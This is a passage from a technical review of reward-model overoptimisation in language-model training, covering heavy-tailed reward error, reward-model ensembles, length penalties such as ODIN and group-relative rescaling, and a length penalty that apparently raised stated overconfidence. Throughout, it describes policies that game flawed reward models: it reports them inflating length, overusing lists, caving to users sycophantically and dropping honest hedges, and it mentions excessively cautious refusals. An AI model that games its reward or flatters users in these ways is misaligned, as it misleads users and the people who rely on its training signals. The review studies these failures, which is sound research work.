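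The penalty has removed a worthless feature but made the answers worse. Both accounts predict that an off-target feature rises when the KL distance is held fixed, but they differ on whether the true reward falls as that feature rises. Under the extremal account, the damage is also hard to forecast, because correlations measured on ordinary responses can show that lists will become more common but not the point at which more lists become a nuisance.

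*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well. Adding the correction to the objective changed the trade-off between KL distance and win rate, but it did not relieve overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Length alone therefore cannot explain the decline in those runs, although the test does not show which other feature was responsible.

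### Heavy-tailed error

The KL penalty can fail to limit the harm from a flawed reward if the reward model makes extreme errors often enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

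The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference policy, except that it very occasionally produces a response with an enormous error. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy, so that one response in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy that produces such responses once in 100,000 times raises the average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL distance from the reference policy of only about 0.00015. If the reward were normally distributed, the same KL distance would raise the average by at most 0.017 standard deviations. Quality is unchanged in 99.999% of responses, so the average true reward stays almost the same unless quality also has extreme values.

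If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound as β shrinks. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice. For instance, a reward model's errors about length are probably related to how good the answer is.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a chat model looked approximately normal. An automated search for high-scoring strings also found none that would let a policy gain much reward at a small KL distance. Producing the best string 1% of the time would have added about 0.026 to the average reward at a KL distance of 13.35. The theorem is therefore more a warning about future rewards than an explanation of Gao's curves. It also guarantees only that such policies exist, and training may never find them.

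The theorem implies that when a reward has several flawed features with independent errors that add up, the heaviest tail among those errors determines the tail of the sum. If developers remove the feature with the heaviest tail, the one with the next heaviest becomes the main danger. This ranking depends on extreme values, so a feature can rank high even when its correlation with reward among ordinary responses is close to zero.

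### Combining several reward models

Unlike a penalty, an ensemble does not require developers to know which feature to penalise. It combines the scores of several reward models, so a response that exploits the quirks of one model gains little from the others.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a version of Gao's set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members. They learned from the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Coste and colleagues combined the scores in three ways:

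- the mean of the members' scores
- the lowest score that any member gives
- the mean minus w times the variance of the members' scores, where w is a chosen weight

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single model. When the experimenters flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators, the improvement was up to about 75%. There was no overoptimisation in either case when the ensemble used the minimum of its members' scores or penalised the variance between them. Using the mean score led to overoptimisation with noisy labels, since one member that greatly overrates a response can still pull up the average.

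Overoptimisation was harder to stop with PPO. Taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalising the variance reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold reward.

### Shared and separate pretraining

All of Coste's ensemble members started from the same pretrained language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked whether that limited the members' diversity. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed in their random seed, which also changed the sample of text they saw. Eisenstein and colleagues then trained five reward models from each language model for each task, which gave them 25 per task and size from which to build ensembles with shared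 or separate pretraining.

The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on held-out preference data. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest models had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when outputs were optimised against one of them. Picking the best of 64 summaries with one reward model raised that model's average score by 2.21 points. The average score rose by 89% as much under reward models with the same pretraining, and by 76% as much under those with different pretraining. Some of the errors that inflate a reward model's scores therefore come from its pretraining, and other models with the same pretraining make them too.

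The table shows how often the selected response beat an ordinary one, as scored by a larger reward model. The results are for the 3-billion-parameter models, with ensembles that average their members' scores.

| Task | Single model | Ensemble, shared pretraining | Ensemble, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

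The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a general language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models. The advantage of separate pretraining was statistically significant for summaries but not for assistant replies.

In reinforcement learning, even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did not always prevent a decline in the judge's average score. With the smallest reward models on the summary task, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered that score from −0.46 to −1.78 for single models and from −0.34 to −0.82 for the mean of five separately pretrained models.

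Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was the best or nearly the best combining rule and that the minimum was generally worse, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues. The strength of the search may explain part of the difference. Best of 64 corresponds to a KL distance of about 3.2, while best of 12,500 corresponds to about 8.4 and gives a single member's overestimates many more chances to decide the outcome.

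### Why shared errors survive averaging

Suppose that each member's error is s + u, where s is the same for every member and u is independent between members. Write S and U for their variances. The average of k members has the error s plus the mean of the u's, and its variance is

S + U/k

If S and U are both 0.5, one model has an error variance of 1. Five models reduce it to 0.6, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5.

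In the regressional account, averaging reward models shrinks the errors that differ between them but leaves the errors they share. If quality has a variance of 1, averaging five models and applying the same selection pressure raises both the quality of the selected response and its shared error by 12%. An ensemble can therefore improve answers while also increasing exploitation of whatever its members all overrate.

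A variance penalty does not solve this. The expected variance between the members' scores is U(k − 1)/k, which does not depend on S, so the members can agree perfectly about a response they all misjudge. The covariance rule gives the same result when the spread of scores replaces the penalised feature. If the members agree about lists, so that lists are no more common where scores diverge, the penalty does not tend to reduce them, and if lists are more common where the members agree, it makes them more frequent.

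Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the ensemble members' scores can reveal a shared error. Adding some quantity to each response's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Distinguishing the two cases requires an outside measure of quality.

Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four reward models against a fifth. Averaging the four reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would have. If the four models' errors have equal variances, this implies a correlation of about 0.56 between them. With that correlation, averaging even an unlimited number of models would reduce the variance only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones. The correlation estimate may be too high, because this method can't distinguish noise in the fifth model from an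 error that the other four share.

They also tested ensembles on school mathematics problems, where known answers give a more reliable measure of quality. Choosing among 32 attempts by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. This was 2.8 percentage points better than a typical single reward model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and no other combining rule was reliably better than the mean. Only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, which leaves little room for differences between the methods to show.

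Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a more optimistic result, that the true reward of the optimal policy approaches its ideal value as an ensemble grows. The proof assumes that the members' errors average out to zero for every response, or equivalently that S is zero. They leave systematic biases to future work.

### Surface features that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that appeared in the policies after reinforcement learning, even with separately pretrained ensembles.

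About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were formatted as lists, compared with roughly 50% of the replies produced under the ensemble and under three of its five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post. On a third task, where the reward measured whether a news summary was factually consistent with its article, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less in them that could be wrong.

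Ranking features by their correlation with human preferences would have missed the lists, putting them near the bottom because they appeared in roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected replies. The reward models may have scored lists more favourably than the labels justified, and ranking features by those scores instead could have caught this. The ranking by human preferences works better for copying and length, because the preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more. Optimisation then increased both far beyond anything in the data.

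Eisenstein and colleagues offer an extremal explanation. The members of an ensemble disagree about borderline cases within the range of the preference data, but far outside it they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Weight averaging and recent tests

Running five reward models takes five times as much compute as running one. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores. If the members differ only slightly in their parameters, each score is approximately a linear function of those differences, so the averaged model's score is close to the mean of the members' scores. The variance calculation, including what it implies about shared errors, then applies to the averaged model too. Weight averaging generally needs members that share their pretraining, because the parameters of separately pretrained networks do not correspond to one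 another. Eisenstein and colleagues note that earlier work on the method had used only members with shared pretraining. The method therefore gives up the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in their experiments.

Weight averaging has nonetheless become a standard baseline. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) compares against a weight average of six reward models, as well as Coste's three combining rules. *UMM-RM* (2025) merges several expert sub-networks within one reward model by taking a weighted average of their parameters.

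In newer experiments, as in older ones, ordinary ensembles were only partly successful. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned mathematics from language models' verdicts instead of from known answers. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one, but in both cases accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses ensembles as a baseline for its own method. On a summarisation task, PPO with one reward model increased the average length of Llama 2 7B's responses from 148 tokens to 346, while PPO with an ensemble increased it to 221. In a test of sycophancy, the rate at which the model gave in to users rose from 36.2% to 71.8% with one reward model and to 51.9% with an ensemble. The ensemble also lowered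 the helpfulness score from 77.4 to 65.0.

The ensemble's responses are shorter than simple averaging would predict. If every reward model gives length a constant weight, the ensemble gives it the average of those weights, and at a fixed β its policy should write answers of about the average length produced by policies trained on the individual members. The members may have disagreed about very long answers in particular, or the single reward model may have favoured length more than most. A difference in KL distance could also explain the shorter responses, since a KL penalty with one reward model had already reduced the average to 271 tokens.

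## Removing length from the reward: penalties, two-headed models and later methods

An ensemble shortens answers only if its members score long ones differently. Developers can also remove length from the reward directly, by subtracting a penalty or by training a reward model to score answers independently of length. The effect on a policy should depend on how much of its reward came from length, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured in *A Long Way to Go* (2023).

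### Length's share of the reward gain

Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD consists of machine-written dialogues. PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

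They sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards within each bin. A policy that had only learned to write longer answers would show no gain within the bins. On WebGPT, gains within bins made up 2% of the total gain in reward. The figure was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the answers were already close to the maximum length and the policy had less to gain by extending them. The WebGPT figure is based on few comparable answers, because PPO had made almost all answers longer. In a run with three times the KL coefficient, the lengths before and after training overlapped more, and gains within bins made up 15% of the total.

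This method attributes any score difference between bins to length. If 200-token answers score higher than 100-token answers because they cover more of the question, the method still counts that difference as an effect of length. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of length itself.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on length:

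1 − |length/L − 1|

The score is highest when an answer reaches the target length L. AlpacaFarm, a panel of simulated annotators built from language models, preferred policies trained on this score to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

Even if the simulated annotators prefer long answers, that can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave answers averaging 141 tokens, which won only 48% of the time. The policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so rewarding length had evidently improved something else too. Under the covariance rule, this could be because features that accompany long answers increase along with length, but picking the longest of eight should have increased the same features. Singhal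 and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference, because it kept the policy away from repetitive padding. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

### Seven interventions on three datasets

Four of the interventions that Singhal and colleagues tried changed PPO:

- tripling the KL coefficient
- rescaling rewards by their running mean and standard deviation
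- replacing answers above a length threshold with other answers from the batch, so that no update encouraged them
- adding a length term, (1 − length/N) × σ, to the reward

In the length term, σ is a running standard deviation of the reward and N is roughly the starting model's average length. An answer N tokens longer than another therefore loses one standard deviation of reward.

The other three changed the reward model's training data. Balancing meant discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. Augmentation added pairs in which an answer to the prompt beat an answer to a different prompt. Truncation kept only the comparisons on which an earlier reward model had been unsure.

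Each cell below gives the mean length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO. A dash means there was no usable run.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Larger KL coefficient | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Long answers replaced | 127, 48% | – | – |
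| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Balanced data | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Augmented data | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Truncated data | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

No method worked on all three datasets. The length penalty stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it removed most of the extra length, but the answers lost to standard PPO's. Balancing the data on Stack was the clearest success, making answers shorter than the starting model's and better than standard PPO's.

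Balancing failed on RLCD and WebGPT for different reasons. On RLCD, it only reduced the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.67 to 0.62, so the reward model still favoured longer answers. On WebGPT, it eliminated the positive correlation, but the reward model then matched held-out human choices only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5%. Once length is corrected for, the optimiser can use only what else the reward model has learned, which on WebGPT was very little.

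The labels favoured longer answers much less than the reward model's scores did. Always choosing the longer answer matches the WebGPT labels 55.7% of the time, but the standard reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's confidence in each comparison during training and found that it stayed near zero for most of them. The model became confident mainly where the longer answer had won, and most of its confident mistakes were cases where the shorter answer had won. Length was apparently the easiest feature to learn, so the model amplified a slight bias in the labels.

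Singhal and colleagues recorded length, reward and simulated preference, but no surface feature other than length. When an intervention shortened answers and lowered the win rate, the cause could have been overcorrection, bias substitution or weaker optimisation, and their measurements aren't enough to tell which.

### ODIN's two heads

If the reward model is the main source of the problem, it makes sense to remove length there. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, did this by giving the reward model two outputs, or heads, in place of one. Each is a weighted sum of the same internal features of the network. The quality head produces a score q and the length head a score l, and in training the sum q + l has to predict which response the annotator preferred. Three further terms join the usual loss:

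|corr(q, length)| − corr(l, length) + |w_q · w_l|

Minimising the first term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero, and minimising the second pushes the length head's towards one. The third term makes the heads' weight vectors, w_q and w_l, perpendicular so that the heads use different features. Developers discard the length head before reinforcement learning, and the policy optimises only q.

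The length head works much like a control variable in a regression. An ordinary reward model must fit every label with a single score, including labels that length predicts well. When a second head accounts for those labels, training pushes the quality head less towards learning length.

Chen and colleagues trained the model on 22,065 human comparisons. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

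The quality head was much more accurate on test pairs where annotators had chosen the longer response (82.4%) than on those where they had chosen the shorter one (45.4%). Annotators chose the longer response in 66% of pairs, so these figures imply that the quality head still preferred the longer response in about 73% of all test pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model.

This may be because the loss measures correlation across a batch of responses to different prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with length across the batch and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, if it is lower overall for prompts that attract long answers. Only the relationship between score and length within each prompt affects what the policy learns. Some of the remaining preference for longer answers may also be legitimate.

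The policies trained on the quality head did improve. Chen and colleagues ran a large search over training settings and compared the best GPT-4 ratings each method achieved at a given average length, so that no method could win just by writing longer answers. At average lengths of about 210 tokens or more, ODIN beat the ordinary reward model, even when runs with the ordinary model included length penalties and limits on extreme rewards. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also favoured ODIN.

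A constant penalty for each token also improved ratings at a given length, but less than ODIN did. Chen and colleagues had the compute for only a few runs with this penalty. They suggest that ODIN does better because a linear penalty can remove only a linear relationship between reward and length.

They checked for off-target effects on four benchmarks of ability. Scores for reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension barely changed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the score rose from 32.7 to about 34.6, compared with about 33.8 under the ordinary reward model. These results are evidence against hidden damage to the model's abilities, but the study did not measure formatting, tone or confidence, which a length correction might also have changed. Evaluations of later corrections that need less compute, such as recalibrating the scores of a finished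 reward model, have the same gap.

### Late decline and cautious refusals

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao and colleagues tested Singhal's length penalty on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with N set to 250 tokens for chat. GPT-4 compared each policy with its starting model throughout training. Under plain PPO, the win rate fell badly in the later stages. The length penalty made training more stable, but the win rate still declined towards the end. Miao and colleagues attribute this decline to habits that a measure of length cannot capture, such as excessive caution.

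Miao and colleagues' evidence for caution is a set of sample answers. In one, a user asks how serial killers got away with murder for so long in the 1970s and 1980s, and the length-penalised policy refuses in a short paragraph. The policy trained without the penalty also refuses, but at several times the length and with repeated advice to seek help, so in this example the penalty shortened the refusal but did not introduce it. They measured the late decline, but their explanation for it is a conjecture because they do not compare how often the two policies refuse.

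There is some reason to take the conjecture seriously. Refusals are often short, so the covariance rule suggests that a length penalty would make them more common. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness and found that its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. They attributed this to short responses, such as refusals, being safe. But a rise in refusals would not distinguish the covariance prediction from the next-in-rank prediction if the reward model also rewarded caution.

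Miao and colleagues propose penalising a signal inside the network instead. As training proceeds, the sum of the absolute values in the policy's internal state usually drops more across the final layer, and the drop is largest in answers that GPT-4 identifies as reward hacking. They subtract a penalty from the reward when this drop differs from its level in the starting model. Adding the penalty to ODIN produced a policy that beat one trained with ODIN alone in 67% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost in 8%. The comparison does not show whether the improvement involved other surface features.

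### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

Stronger evidence that a length fix can hold comes from Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. Their method, group-relative reward rescaling, replaces the reward R with

R / (1 + α × length / average length)

The average covers the answers that GRPO samples for one prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. Because the factor multiplies the reward, an answer with a reward of zero stays at zero however short it is.

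Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a hard problem, with lengths of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens, and all four fail. Without a length penalty, this group provides no learning signal. Subtracting a penalty proportional to length gives the attempts different rewards, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small the penalty is. From this group, the policy can learn only to give up sooner. Under the multiplicative rule, all four rewards and advantages stay at zero.

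Li and colleagues report that subtracting a length penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried, as the policy rapidly shortened its answers. Chen and colleagues had found milder effects with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm. Neither algorithm divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which may explain part of the difference.

For the chat experiments, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with a single reward model. They tested the trained models on Arena-Hard, which doesn't adjust for length, and on AlpacaEval, which does. A language model judges the responses in both benchmarks.

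| | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GRPO with rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's Arena-Hard answers. With rescaling, the model improved slightly more and its answers stayed almost the same length. On the smaller model, plain GRPO lowered the length-adjusted score and rescaling raised it. If the judges' scores reflect quality, the true reward rose, so this is not bias substitution.

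The correction was very weak. In the chat runs α was 0.00133, so an answer of twice the average length lost about 0.13% of its reward relative to one of average length. A difference that small can still matter late in training, because the reward had a ceiling of 1. As answers approach that ceiling, their scores become nearly equal, and GRPO's rescaling magnifies the remaining differences. This would explain why length first increased in these runs and then fell once the reward had levelled off.

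A multiplicative correction still follows the covariance rule. For small α, the method penalises the product of reward and relative length. When answers to a prompt score about equally well, this is almost the same as penalising length, so a confident tone would still become more common if short answers tended to have it. Li and colleagues measured scores and length in their chat tests but did not examine tone or formatting, so a judge that favours neat headings could have contributed to the higher scores.

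### Length penalties in reasoning training

Developers also penalise length when they train models to reason, because long chains of reasoning use a lot of compute. The reward here usually comes from checking the final answer, so it has no learned bias towards length to correct. Any loss of quality appears directly as wrong answers.

The effect of a length penalty depends on how it treats easy and hard problems. Li and colleagues compared several schemes on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and the easier MATH500. Plain GRPO scored 41.0% on AIME and 87.2% on MATH500. A fixed limit of 4,000 tokens mostly removed reasoning that the hard problems needed. It reduced the AIME score to 32.5% but left MATH500 almost unchanged at 86.5%, with a quarter of the tokens.

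Another scheme, which penalises a correct answer according to how many standard deviations its length lies above the group's average, caused the opposite damage. Lengths hardly vary on easy problems, so a few extra tokens incur a heavy penalty. At the stronger of two settings, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 60.5%, while AIME stayed at 41.3%. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, one of these models wrote a single line of faulty working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. Group-relative rescaling scored 44.0% on AIME and 88.7% on MATH500, with fewer tokens than plain GRPO on both.

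Other experiments also suggest that indiscriminate penalties do the most harm. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME problems. Directing the penalty at unimportant steps cut the average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens without reducing average accuracy.

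A penalty can also change which part of a response grows. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) tracked the lengths of a model's reasoning and final answer separately. Without a penalty, the answers grew quickly and the reasoning stayed about the same length. With a penalty, the reasoning grew too, and the answers were shorter than without it. The penalty did not target reasoning length, but the developers wanted it to increase.

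The widest set of off-target measurements comes from a forum post by Luc Feron and a co-author, *side effects of length penalty in rl*. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics for 100 steps of a GRPO variant, with a penalty that applied only to correct answers. They then looked for changes in other behaviour:

- **Shortcuts.** The original model correctly counted the spelling mistakes in a long text in 94% of 100 attempts. The penalised model managed 84%, and in half of its failures it had judged whole paragraphs instead of checking each word.
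- **Refusals.** On tasks involving fraud or deception, curt refusals became more common and nuanced ones less so. The overall refusal rate changed little.
- **Chat behaviour.** Tests on real conversations found no change in hallucination, confusion, hostile tone or missing information.
- **Faithfulness.** When a hint made the model change its answer to a multiple-choice question, its reasoning more often admitted that it had relied on the hint.

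Feron and his co-author also counted how often per token the model wrote "wait", a sign that it was going back over its work. Among correct answers to the same training prompt, the longest had a higher rate on average than the shortest, and the rate fell as training went on, as the covariance rule predicts. On the multiple-choice questions, however, the penalised model used the word about as often as a model trained without the penalty.

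The result for faithfulness fits less well. If the penalty had only shifted probability towards shorter answers, the trained model would have been as faithful at each length as the original. Feron and his co-author calculated that, at the strongest penalty, the change in length alone left 59% of the rise in faithfulness unexplained. Part of the remainder may come from the mathematics training itself, since they compared the trained model with the one before any reinforcement learning. The test questions also differed from the training problems, and the covariance rule does not cover prompts outside training. They did not measure stated confidence, the feature that rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length with GRPO.

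## A length penalty that was followed by overconfidence

The length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues tracked stated confidence and sycophancy as well as length and accuracy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open chat model with 3 billion parameters, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions. The scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model. Each answer earned

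reward model's score − λ × tokens/100

With λ at 8, an answer must score 4 points higher on the reward model to match one that is 50 tokens shorter. Lamparth and colleagues did four training runs with different random seeds at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. Each run had 600 GRPO steps, with four answers to one prompt per step, so it trained on only about 2,400 answers.

The penalty had little to correct. Without it, the mean length rose only from 192 tokens to 204, although a cap of 256 tokens during training also limited growth. The weaker penalty brought the mean down to 188, slightly below the starting point, and the stronger one to 170. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that this reward model even disfavours padding in school mathematics. It ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 75.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 67.7% when it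 was verbose. The stronger penalty therefore gave the policy a new incentive to be brief, beyond cancelling any preference for long answers.

### Measuring confidence, accuracy and sycophancy

Lamparth and colleagues measured confidence and accuracy on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Using a prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), they instructed the model to give its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct, keeping the guess as short as possible and adding nothing else. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each guess matched the reference answer.

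Expected calibration error compares the stated probabilities with accuracy. Answers are sorted into ten bins by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. If a model states 0.9 every time and is right 70% of the time, its calibration error is 0.2.

A model can have a calibration error of zero even when its stated confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. Tian and colleagues give the example of a system that guesses at random between two options and always states 50% confidence. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, detects this failure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

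The sycophancy test comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). After the model answers a factual question, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asks for a final answer. The regressive flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and the overall flip rate is the share of all answers that change.

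The last measure is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that the model answers with a single letter.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
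| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Regressive flip rate | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Overall flip rate | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At λ = 8, the changes in length, confidence, TriviaQA accuracy, calibration error and AUROC were all statistically significant. At λ = 4, the length reduction was significant, but the signs of overconfidence were at or near the threshold for significance. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the borderline results to the small number of runs.

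### Errors account for most of the calibration loss

The difference between mean confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 without a penalty to 0.43 at λ = 8. Most of that increase came from a 0.15 fall in accuracy, while mean confidence rose by only 0.04, from 0.80 to 0.84.

Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, as the fall in AUROC shows. AUROC depends only on how the stated probabilities rank the answers, so lowering every probability by the same rule would not fix this.

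Confidence and accuracy also responded differently to the size of the penalty. The weaker penalty produced about half of the full reduction in length (16 of 34 tokens) and about half of the rise in confidence, but only 0.04 of the 0.15 fall in accuracy and 0.01 of the 0.07 fall in AUROC. Accuracy and AUROC fell mostly between λ = 4 and λ = 8, which suggests that their fall had a different cause from the rise in confidence.

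The four runs at λ = 8 must have differed widely. The 95% interval for their mean accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, whereas sampling 1,000 questions would alone give a margin of about ±0.03. Some runs probably lost far more accuracy than others, so the mean of 0.41 may not describe any of them well.

The figures for λ = 8 are also slightly inconsistent. On a single set of answers, calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, yet the calibration error is 0.41 and the difference is 0.43, which rounding does not explain. Perhaps some replies contained no readable probability and were counted as wrong in the accuracy figure but left out of the calibration error. If so, roughly 5% of replies failed this way, which would account for about 0.02 of the fall in accuracy.

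### Hedging and the reward for confidence

Lamparth and colleagues propose a mechanism with two parts. First, hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them. They cite evidence that models write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they qualify and elaborate, and that these longer answers tend to be worse. Second, reward models score confident wording higher. A policy that drops a hedge therefore reduces its length penalty and also gets a higher score from the reward model.

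There is good evidence that reward models penalise hedging. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* reports that reward models used for PPO give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whatever their quality. Fein and colleagues tested the same Skywork model that Lamparth and colleagues used. They put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared these with wrong answers stated plainly. Averaged over four sets of questions, the hedge lowered the correct answers' win rate by 27.1 percentage points. When both answers were wrong, the model scored the hedged one higher at most 10% of the time.

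The preference for confident text probably comes from human raters. Lamparth and colleagues cite studies in which raters marked down expressions of uncertainty and were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text.

The evidence is weaker for stated probabilities, which are what the experiment measured. Fein and colleagues also appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and recorded which label the reward model preferred. For the Skywork model, the preferred label correlated with whether the answer was correct at 0.35, the best result among five reward models before any correction. The model penalises hedging phrases heavily, but it matches confidence labels to correctness comparatively well. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a library for analysing reward models, even reports that a Skywork model scored confident wording lower, but it used only two pairs of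 responses.

A further difficulty is that stated confidence did not rise in the runs without a penalty, which used the same reward model. If the reward for sounding sure were enough by itself to raise confidence, 600 steps should have raised it at least a little. Either that reward matters only when brevity is also rewarded, or the slight growth in length offset it, or the runs were too short.

These runs do count against the explanation that GRPO caused the overconfidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can make a model overconfident when it learns to predict uncertain outcomes. But all twelve runs used GRPO, so if this were the cause, the overconfidence would probably have appeared without the penalty too.

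The hedging mechanism also cannot have acted directly on the answers in the confidence test. The TriviaQA prompt allowed only a guess and a number, and writing 0.84 takes no fewer words than 0.80. For the mechanism to explain the result, the policy must have learned to sound more assured on chat prompts and carried that over to the probabilities it stated. This is plausible, since the same parameters produce both, but the experiment did not test it.

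### Shorter answers and the fall in accuracy

Dropping a hedge does not make a correct answer wrong, so the fall in accuracy needs a separate explanation. The simplest is that brief answers leave out something the reader needs, which could well happen on chat prompts but seems less likely on TriviaQA, where a guess is already only a few words long.

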